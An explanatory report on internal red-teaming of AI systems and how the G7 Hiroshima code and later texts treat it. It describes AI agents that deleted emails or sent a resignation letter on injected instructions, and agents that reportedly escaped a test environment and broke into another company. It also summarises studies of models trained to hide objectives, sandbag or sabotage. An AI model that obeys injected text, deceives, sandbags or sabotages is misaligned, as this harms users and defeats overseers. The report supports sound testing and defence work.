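# Internal red-teaming of AI systems under the G7 code of conduct

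## What is internal red-teaming?

Internal red-teaming is testing in which people who work for an AI system's developer attack the system as an adversary would, to find flaws the developer can fix. Large AI companies do this before and after they release a model, and governments have begun to ask for it. The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code), from October 2023, is a voluntary list of eleven actions that includes red-teaming as an example of how to test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting framework, a questionnaire through which organisations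 publish how they apply the code.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic used internal red-teaming while preparing a browser extension that would let its model Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's Chrome browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which Claude had to process an inbox containing a hostile email. The email was made to look like it came from an employer, asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task, and the model acts on them as if the user had given them.

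Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new defences, the attack success rate was 23.6%. This rate is the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) counts as successful. Anthropic then improved the standing instructions that Claude receives before any request, blocked some categories of high-risk website and began testing classifiers, programs that flag suspicious content. An email that had worked before now failed, because Claude treated it as a likely phishing attempt. The overall rate fell to 11.2%, and Anthropic limited the first pilot to 1,000 users while it worked on the remaining attacks.

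In red-teaming, a finding is the record of one such flaw, with the evidence for it and a severity rating. A finding can stay useful after the flaw is first fixed. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026), the company adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. By then, no attack in the company's original test succeeded against the newest models, even without extra defences, so Anthropic replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without added safeguards, and never with all of them switched on.

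### From war games to AI

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army. In the early nineteenth century its officers trained on a tabletop war game, *Kriegsspiel*, with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

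The idea that an organisation should set up its own opponent is nearly as old as the term "red team". *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes a red team as a team that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, with members from inside or outside. One of its examples is a US Navy programme that began in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit in American missile submarines. The board counted devil's advocates and advisory boards as red teams, along with teams that play the enemy. AI developers have mostly adopted the practice of playing the enemy, and Majumdar and colleagues regard that as a loss, because a red team in the older sense would also ask whether a system is worth building at all.

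Accounts differ on when red-teaming was first applied to computers. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, dates it to the penetration tests of the 1960s and 1970s, while Majumdar and colleagues date it to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems. Much of the difference depends on whether a penetration test counts as red-teaming. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group of people with permission to imitate a likely attacker against an organisation's defences, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

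Few people in AI outside military or security circles knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. A traditional security team mostly looks for flaws that could harm its own organisation, whereas an AI red team also looks for dangerous advice, discriminatory answers and damage to users' mental health. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the aim as covering a system's whole "harm surface" and acknowledges that the field lacks a coherent theory.

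What counts as a fix also changed. Programmers can often fix a security flaw in ordinary software with a small change to the code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known remedy. For these, the developer can only make attacks rarer, harder or less harmful, and the 11.2% in Anthropic's pilot is an example.

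### What the attackers attack

A company that reports having "red-teamed its AI" may have attacked the model, its safeguards, the product, or the company's own computer systems. Public discussions often don't distinguish between these targets, even though good results on one don't rule out serious weaknesses in another.

The model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces a response. To test it alone, the developer switches off the protections around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests and known limits, includes such a test. OpenAI gave the model, without those protections, a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the subject. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59.0%, but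 low scores were to be expected because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only one layer of its defences.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Refusal training is built into the model, while filters and monitoring operate around it. At this level, testers attack the outer safeguards and the model together. OpenAI did this with Astra in a separate exercise, an automated search for new jailbreaks. Its red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce, neither of which outside users see. They found further jailbreaks that drew out help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations.

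The outer layers can greatly change a red-team result. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, scores far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and hand them to Opus 4.8. Readers of a red-team result therefore need to know which layers were on.

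The product is the model and its safeguards connected to tools and data, such as a browser, a mailbox or a company's files. An attack on the product need not come from the user. Anthropic's email test belongs to this group, and so does an attack described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a browser with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections that work against the agent, and the model wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. Atlas was already on the market, and OpenAI used the exploit to strengthen its defences. After its automated red-teaming found a new class of such attacks, OpenAI sent users a retrained agent with stronger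 safeguards.

The company's own systems hold the model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Someone who can alter them may change the model's behaviour for every user, a risk that Grzelak, Olive and Pande of Google stress in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*. Attacks on the weights look like ordinary hacking or insider theft, and even a model that refuses every jailbreak is vulnerable to them. The Hiroshima code includes red-teaming under its action on testing and the protection of weights under a separate action on security controls.

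Sinha and colleagues argue that the same people should test all of this together, because real attackers go for the weakest point, whether or not it is an "AI problem". They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and the AI papers skipped routine stages of a security exercise, such as scanning and vulnerability analysis. Others hold that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The case for joint testing is strong for products, where one attack can combine a hostile web page with a carelessly granted permission. It is weaker for questions such as whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, which call for a biologist more than a network specialist. Even a joint team should report its results separately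 for each target.

### How it differs from other kinds of testing

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model and scores the answers by the same rules, whereas a red-teamer changes the attack based on how the system responds. OpenAI used both approaches on Astra. Besides the fixed set of jailbreaks, it ran attackers that adjusted their strategy over several turns of conversation, and it counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. The two approaches overlap, since developers turn old red-team attacks into fixed tests and rerun them on new models. These reruns show whether old vulnerabilities have stayed fixed but give little information about new ones.

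Penetration testing is the practice most similar to red-teaming. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) describes it as authorised testers mimicking real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. The glossary defines "red teaming" more broadly, as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour that serves to improve defences. Penetration testers usually start with a piece of technology and look for ways in, while a red team starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what skill and access, and to what end. The team may use trickery or a long conversation if such an attacker would.

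In an audit, an examiner compares a company's practices and records with a set of requirements. A system can satisfy every requirement and still be vulnerable to an attack that the requirements don't cover. But auditors can check whether red-teaming took place and whether anyone dealt with the findings.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Participants choose what to attack and when. The Hiroshima code puts bounties under its action on finding vulnerabilities after deployment, separate from the testing that developers should do beforehand.

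### Who does the attacking

Internal red-teaming covers any attack by people whom the developer employs and directs. Much of this work is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which one model attacks the target and another judges the outcome. The exercise is still internal when the developer's staff build and run this setup.

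External testing is any testing done by people outside the developer, and these testers vary widely. Some are experts the developer hires. Four private red-teaming firms, for example, attacked Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and none found a jailbreak severe enough to meet the criteria OpenAI had set. OpenAI also published the outcome. External testing is independent only if the developer controls neither the method nor the publication, so paid work on these terms is not independent.

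Independent researchers choose their own targets. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on two of them, Nakibly and Babo, who showed that an ordinary-looking email titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items" could carry commands in tiny or white-on-white text that a person would never notice. A ChatGPT agent read and followed the commands. OpenAI fixed the flaw and said it welcomed such research. Independent researchers are free to publish their findings, but they usually have to work without access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's own staff could see.

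Government testers fall somewhere in between. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made these useless to an attacker, but then found a way round those protections. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. A government body has no product to sell, but when it relies on the developer for access, its independence depends on the terms of the arrangement.

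### Where red-teaming sits among security controls

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a security failure. Preventive controls stop an attack from succeeding. For example, Claude's users can block it from particular websites, and a company can restrict which employees can access the model weights. Detective controls reveal that something is wrong. For example, a monitor can flag unusual traffic leaving a server. Corrective controls limit or repair the damage, for instance by ending a session that an attacker has taken over or replacing a vulnerable model with a retrained one.

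Grzelak and colleagues class red-teaming as security assurance, meaning the work of checking that other controls do what their designers intended. Red-teaming does not itself block intruders or raise an alarm about them, but in their account Google's red teams also test whether the staff who watch for intrusions notice the attack and respond in time. Yet Majumdar and colleagues note that NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes controls for red-team exercises. Among preventive, detective and corrective controls, red-teaming is closest to a detective control, though it detects weaknesses rather than break-ins. It corrects nothing until someone acts on the findings, and Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without that follow-up "merely a performative exercise".

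## What do the G7 texts ask for, and is red-teaming required?

The Hiroshima code does not require anyone to red-team, and its action on security controls does not mention the practice. The code names red-teaming only as an example, but relies on it more than that suggests. A company that released a very capable model without any red-teaming would struggle to claim that it had followed the code.

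### Where the wording came from

The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders launched in May 2023 to coordinate their policies on generative AI. In a statement of 30 October 2023, the leaders welcomed the code and a set of Guiding Principles (G7, 2023). They called on developers to commit to applying the code but did not ask them to do the same for the Principles.

The two texts overlap a great deal, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) explain in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The final version of the Principles, which ministers endorsed in December 2023, contains twelve general principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI. The code gives developers more specific instructions under eleven of the twelve. It omits the one on trustworthy and responsible use, presumably because that concerns users more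 than developers. Only the code details when, where and for which risks the G7 would like developers to test. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Documents of Achievement* lists both texts as major components of a single policy framework, which the G7 intends to review and update as the technology changes.

Much of the code's language on testing appeared a few months earlier in the voluntary commitments from leading AI companies that the White House announced in July 2023. The first commitment was to internal and external red-teaming of their models. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that endorsed the commitments. The companies promised to pay particular attention to five kinds of risk: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the use of tools and control of physical systems;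 self-replication; and societal harms such as bias. The code includes all five, partly in the same words.

The G7 made red-teaming an example of a testing method, whereas before it had been the commitment itself. The G7 also began asking for external testing to be independent.

The American text covered cybersecurity and insider threats in a commitment about protecting unreleased model weights, separate from red-teaming, and the G7 code keeps that division. The G7 may therefore have left red-teaming out of the action on security controls simply because it followed the American structure. The omission is weak evidence that governments thought red-teaming had nothing to do with security.

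### What Action 1 covers

In Action 1, the G7 asks developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This includes using "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", through a combination of methods "such as red-teaming", and addressing the weaknesses they find.

The code never uses the phrase "internal red-teaming". "Internal" describes the testing, so a developer could run benchmarks in-house, leave all red-teaming to independent outsiders and still match the wording.

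The G7 also asks developers to test in secure environments, since a model that is good at hacking could damage other people's systems during an exercise. Testing should happen at several checkpoints, in particular before the system goes on the market, so a single exercise in the last week before a release is not enough. Developers should try to make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and they should keep their technical documentation up to date. For a red team, this would mean keeping records that let a later reader trace an attack to its fix.

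Developers who follow the code commit to giving attention, "as appropriate", to seven areas of risk:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, including the ways in which AI could make it easier for people outside governments to develop or obtain weapons.
2. **Offensive cyber capabilities**, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The G7 notes that these skills also have defensive uses and that a developer may have good reason to include them.
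3. **Risks to health and safety**, including those that arise when a system uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure.
4. **Self-replication**, meaning models that make copies of themselves, and models that train other models.
5. **Risks to society, individuals and communities**, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
6. **Threats to democratic values and human rights**, including help with disinformation.
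7. **Chain reactions**, in which one event has serious effects on a whole city, field of activity or community.

Some of these risks suit red-teaming better than others. A red-teamer can try to extract instructions for making a weapon, or check whether an attacker can misuse an agent's tools. Discrimination is harder to demonstrate with one successful attack because it is usually a statistical pattern across many answers. A chain reaction would spread through banks, hospitals or power companies that the developer doesn't own and can't attack. So the G7 had good reason to ask for a combination of methods.

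All seven areas concern harm that an AI system might do or help someone else do. The G7 covers theft of the system separately, under Action 6.

### Testing and security in the other actions

Red-teaming comes up in only one other place in the code, although several actions touch on the work of a red team.

| Action | What the G7 asks developers to do | Typical wording | Names red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
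| 1. Risks across the lifecycle | Test internally and externally, and address what the tests find | "should", "as appropriate" | Yes, as an example |
| 2. Flaws after release | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and consider rewards for outsiders who report flaws | "should", "encouraged to consider" | No |
| 3. Public reporting | Publish a report on every significant new release | "should include, for example" | Yes, its results |
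| 4. Sharing information | Share evaluation reports and news of attempts to get round safeguards | "as appropriate" | No |
| 6. Security controls | Protect weights, algorithms, servers and data, and manage vulnerabilities | "may include", "should" | No |

Under Action 3, a developer's public report should include the results of red-teaming it carried out to decide whether a system is fit to leave the development stage. The G7 therefore treats red-teaming as a check before release that can affect whether the system is released. It also assumes that the red-teaming has happened, which leaves a loophole because a developer that has done none has no results to publish. The G7 gives no guidance on how much detail to include, which is a problem when the result is a working attack.

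Action 2 applies once a system is on the market, and most of it concerns monitoring and reports from outsiders. Action 1 also applies throughout deployment, so internal attacks on a released product, such as OpenAI's attacks on its Atlas browser, could fall under either action.

Under Action 6, the G7 asks for "robust security controls", including physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Developers should keep model weights in a secure environment and limit access to them. They should assess their cybersecurity risks and run a programme to detect insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. They should have a process for managing vulnerabilities and regularly review whether their security measures are still good enough.

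The last two requests allow red-teaming but don't require it. A company can manage only the vulnerabilities it knows about, and it can find some by having its own staff attack its systems. A review of security measures can include a simulated break-in. But automated scans, code reviews and audits would also satisfy the text. Action 6 is even less relevant to red-teamers who try to get dangerous answers out of a model, because it is about securing the model and their work is mostly about preventing harm to people.

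### Expected or required?

The best case for calling red-teaming an expected control comes from reading the actions together. Red-teaming is the only evaluation method that the G7 names in Action 1, and its results belong in the public reports under Action 3. A company that publishes such a report without red-team results leaves an obvious gap. The G7 also wants the tests in Action 1 to identify vulnerabilities and guide the response to security risks, so the code connects red-teaming with security even though Action 6 does not. Habuka and Socol de la Osa put both actions in the same group, "risk management and governance", and give red-teaming as their example of rigorous testing.

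A voluntary text, which lawyers call "soft law", can also have practical force. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, soft law can shape what companies regard as good governance, serve as a reference in private contracts and even influence decisions about civil liability. If a company released a powerful model without red-teaming it and the model then helped someone cause serious harm, a lawyer for the victims could cite the code as a description of what a careful developer would have done, but a court might not agree.

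Several features of the code suggest that red-teaming is not required. The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance" and asks organisations to follow it in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so the developer of a modest model can reasonably do less than the developer of a leading one. The code contains no penalties, does not define red-teaming, and sets no minimum for the number of attackers, the hours they spend or the access they get. A company could therefore truthfully tell the public that it had red-teamed a system after two employees tested it for an afternoon.

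Even the code's scope is uncertain. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems", but Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that nobody has settled whether to identify these by the amount of computation, the size and quality of the training data or some other measure. In their view, the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use.

Red-teaming is therefore not required, but it is fair to say that the G7 expects it from developers of the most capable models. Their systems carry the greatest risks, and the G7 condition is that effort should match risk, so these developers have the least room to skip it. The text supports a weaker claim about *internal* red-teaming. The G7 expects developers to do some of their own testing, and red-teaming is the most obvious form for part of that testing.

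The practical effect of the request also depends on the country. The G7 expressly allows each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way, and asks developers to follow them while governments work on more lasting rules. Japan built the Principles for advanced AI into its *AI Guidelines for Business*, which are voluntary, whereas the European Union has a binding AI Act. A company could treat the same testing request as advice in one market and as a rough preview of its legal duties in another.

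### What the G7 added in 2026

The G7 calls the code a living document, but its members have recently put more effort into the reporting framework that accompanies it. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) praised a revised version of that framework but mentioned no revision of the code.

In the declaration's section on secure AI, the ministers recognise that AI systems can have design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They don't mention red-teaming, but they promise discussions with the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. This could matter a good deal for red-teaming, because attack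 success rates of 5% at one company and 10% at another are hard to compare if the two used different attacks.

At their June summit in Evian, France, G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. The leaders were still working out the scheme, but that access could help other governments do their own testing.

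The G7's cybersecurity specialists have worked on a more technical problem. A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software, much like the ingredients on a food packet. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group has drawn up guidance on what such a list should contain for an AI system, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published it. Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* describes seven groups of entries:

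- information about the list itself, such as its creator and date
- the system as a whole, including its producers and data flows
- the models in it, with their versions, training methods and limitations
- the datasets, including their origin and sensitivity
- the software and hardware on which the system runs
- security properties, such as encryption, access controls, measures against adversarial attacks and references to known vulnerabilities
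- performance indicators, such as robustness and response to incidents

The entries on security and performance come closest to covering red-teaming. A developer could use them to record defences that its red team has tested or vulnerabilities that the team has found. If a red team discovers a flaw in a model that many products share, the list would also help the companies behind those products check whether they are affected. But a company could complete every entry without doing any red-teaming, since it can list defences that nobody has tested by attacking them.

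The ministers discussed advanced models again at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, after which France, as host, issued a chair's statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), gives a detailed account based on the Japanese ministry's provisional translation. The statement covers risks from cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could end in a loss of control, and risks from misuse by malicious people. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before and during a model's release, to identify, assess and reduce risks. This is almost the same as the opening sentence of Action 1, written three years earlier.

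The statement also preserves the voluntary approach. It envisages voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts and draws on existing bodies and tools, including international standards organisations and the reporting framework. The ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when serious developments affected several policy areas, but left it as an option. A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration that every minister has adopted.

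Political support for the Hiroshima process has grown. Its Friends Group, an association of supporting governments, began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union, 春夏冬 reports. Membership spreads the code's ideas but does not make them binding.

### The Paris Call

The firmest recent language on internal red-teaming comes from outside the G7, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that produced the call on 9 November 2026. The call acknowledges the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork.

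Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains a passage for developers of the most advanced models, who recognise the importance of internal governance that "must mandate" several practices, including "rigorous internal red-teaming" and reporting lines that protect a company's own researchers. The passage uses "internal" and "red-teaming" together, as the White House commitments did, whereas the G7 had kept the two words separate.

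In the same passage, the developers "commit" to disclosing known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, but they only "recognize the importance" of rules that would make internal red-teaming mandatory. They promise to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. They plan a public repository that "could" include red-teaming protocols, which would let outsiders see in one place, for the first time, how different companies conduct red-teaming.

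*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the document for lacking enforcement power. The text also sets no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

Sources differ on which governments signed. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc names the same six. The list from Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which might explain the additions. But on 11 November, a day after the Dutch government published its list, Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported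 that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had taken part in the meeting without signing the final document. The French and Dutch versions of the declaration call for quick results on verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits the word "verification".

Of the G7 countries, only Canada and France appear on every list. Japan and the United Kingdom appear on only some, and Germany, Italy and the United States appear on none. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc, but his government did not sign. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so adding the Paris wording on internal red-teaming to a G7 text that year would require the support of a chair that has not endorsed it.

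## Why would a framework count attacks by a developer's own staff as a security control?

The case for internal red-teaming rests on the claims that someone has to attack an AI system before real adversaries do, because ordinary testing leaves too much unexamined, and that the developer's own staff are well placed to do it. A reader can accept the first claim and still want outsiders to do the work.

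### Why someone has to attack the system

Programmers usually test ordinary software against a specification, a description of what the program should do with each kind of input. For example, a tester can check that a payroll program deducts the right tax. Nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose model, because people can ask it anything, in any wording. A developer can adopt a policy against helping with weapons, but the policy won't list every prompt that might lead the model to break it.

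Tests on samples therefore prove less than they do for ordinary software. Grzelak and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different answers at different times, so a few good results in a row give less assurance. They add that sample tests cannot rule out bad behaviour on an input that an attacker has crafted. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding one. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and may need only one that works.

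Attackers also adapt when a developer blocks a trick, by changing the wording or hiding the instruction somewhere else. OpenAI expects this to continue and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to online scams. A developer therefore needs testers who adapt, as well as reruns of old attacks. The automated attacker that OpenAI built for its Atlas browser adapts by trying a draft attack in a simulator, reading how the target agent reasoned and acted, revising the attack, and trying again. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

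The case for searching for flaws before release is strongest for models with public weights and for systems that can take irreversible actions. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can retrain it or tighten a filter, and every user gets the change. But once a company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall the flawed version. Fixing a flaw also doesn't always undo the harm it caused. OpenAI could retrain its browser agent, but it could not have unsent a real resignation letter.

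Developers can also reduce the harm that flaws cause. Grzelak and colleagues suggest a layer of fixed rules around the model, such as a filter that accepts only a safe subset of web code. Programmers can test such a filter like any other software. Developers can also restrict an agent to a short list of tools, which limits the damage it can do when someone tricks it. Where such limits are practical, they are probably more useful than another round of attacks. But developers cannot use a fixed rule to tell whether a paragraph of chemistry advice is dangerous, and tight limits make a general-purpose agent much less useful.

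### Why the developer's own staff

The attackers don't have to be employees, but the usual argument for using employees starts with their access. Staff can work with the weights, the training data, unreleased versions and copies of the model without safeguards. Outside evaluators can often do little more than send prompts and read the answers, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, chains of thought or model internals, although developers acknowledge that such information matters for their own confidence in their safeguards.

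Outside investigators may get only limited access even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

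Staff also have more time than outside testers. They can attack a model while it is still in training and again after every change, which fits the G7's request for tests at several checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders who arrive a week before launch may find a flaw, but one that began in the training data is expensive to correct by then.

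Secrecy is a weaker argument, because it justifies choosing outside evaluators carefully but not excluding them. A working method for getting weapons advice out of a model is dangerous in itself, and evaluators with deep access to the safeguards would learn how to get past them. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry technical knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues take these risks seriously but consider leaks unlikely. They recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised document rooms. A developer can also provide an interface that shows some of a model's internals without handing over the weights. Employees can leak secrets too, which is why the G7 asks for programmes against insider threats.

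The last advantage of an internal team is that it can take a flaw straight to the people who train the model to get it fixed, while an outsider can only report it and wait. At OpenAI, engineers can also use the records of successful attacks on Atlas to see where to improve monitoring or the agent's standing instructions. But the company decides what gets fixed, so a red team whose managers ignore it is not much better off than an outsider.

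### The blind auditing experiment

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the access argument in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by studying whether investigators would notice if a model had a hidden goal. Nobody knows whether a real model has such a goal, so the researchers trained a language model to pursue one and conceal it. The goal was based on reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Human teams who did not know the goal then tried to discover it.

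*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the objective. Access seems to have made the difference. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only an API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies) did not.

This is good evidence that access can help, but weak evidence about employees in particular. Outsiders with the same weights and data would have had the same advantage, so the result equally supports giving outsiders more access. Unlike real insiders, the teams didn't know how the model was trained. That knowledge might lead staff straight to a flaw or convince them that the flaw could not exist. The failure of a single team is also weak evidence, because teams differ in skill and the experiment used only one planted objective.

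Human teams cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same game to AI agents, which could start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The most important tools were interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside the network, and a search tool for the training data. This fits the original result. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agents, so the percentages may overstate the agents' ability.

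Other experiments suggest that access is less decisive. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret political loyalty, and gave an AI investigator different tools to identify them. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, it succeeded in 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped with some targets and hurt with others, depending on how the researchers had trained the targets. The best tool required more than a normal chat window but neither the weights nor the training data, so a developer could fairly easily give outsiders the access they would need to use it.

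Deep access does not guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified only one model correctly with access to the weights, and two when they could also train the models.

How much access helps also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out different audits, varying how much of the target model the networks could see and how many queries they could make. Extra queries helped more than extra access when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access mattered most when detecting lies by language models, but nearly all of the benefit came from seeing one internal layer. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the detectors scored 0.92 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1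 is perfect. Without it, they scored only 0.90 even with 3,000 transcripts. The average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies the detectors had not been trained on, even with full access and the maximum amount of data.

The closest thing to a test of real insiders is Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's actual pre-release audits, had two hours to tell them apart with the help of an automated red-teaming agent, and classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to spot among some 2,100 transcripts for the five models. Bowman found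 that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Inside knowledge probably helped, because the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's own work. The researchers conclude that without data from that kind of work, the saboteurs would be hard to tell from harmless models. But the test was easy in one important respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior. No outside team took the same test, so it cannot show that insiders do better.

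### When detection becomes control

The main objection to calling red-teaming a control is that it corrects nothing by itself. One reply is that NIST already lists red-team exercises in its catalogue of controls. myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* reproduces the entry, which places them under penetration testing. The listing shows that red-teaming can be called a control, but not that it corrects anything. The entry also concerns attacks on an organisation's systems, which is a narrower subject than persuading a model to give harmful advice.

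Red-teaming becomes a security control when it is part of a process that changes the system. Somebody must first fix the flaws the red team finds. At Google, according to Grzelak and colleagues, findings also go to the staff who scan for known weaknesses and those who watch for intrusions, so that they can set up a permanent automatic check for a flaw that was first found by hand.

The red team then has to attack again, because otherwise the company doesn't know whether its fix worked. A fix may block the exact wording of an attack but miss a close variant, or it may create a new weakness elsewhere. The retest should therefore include the original attack and new versions of it.

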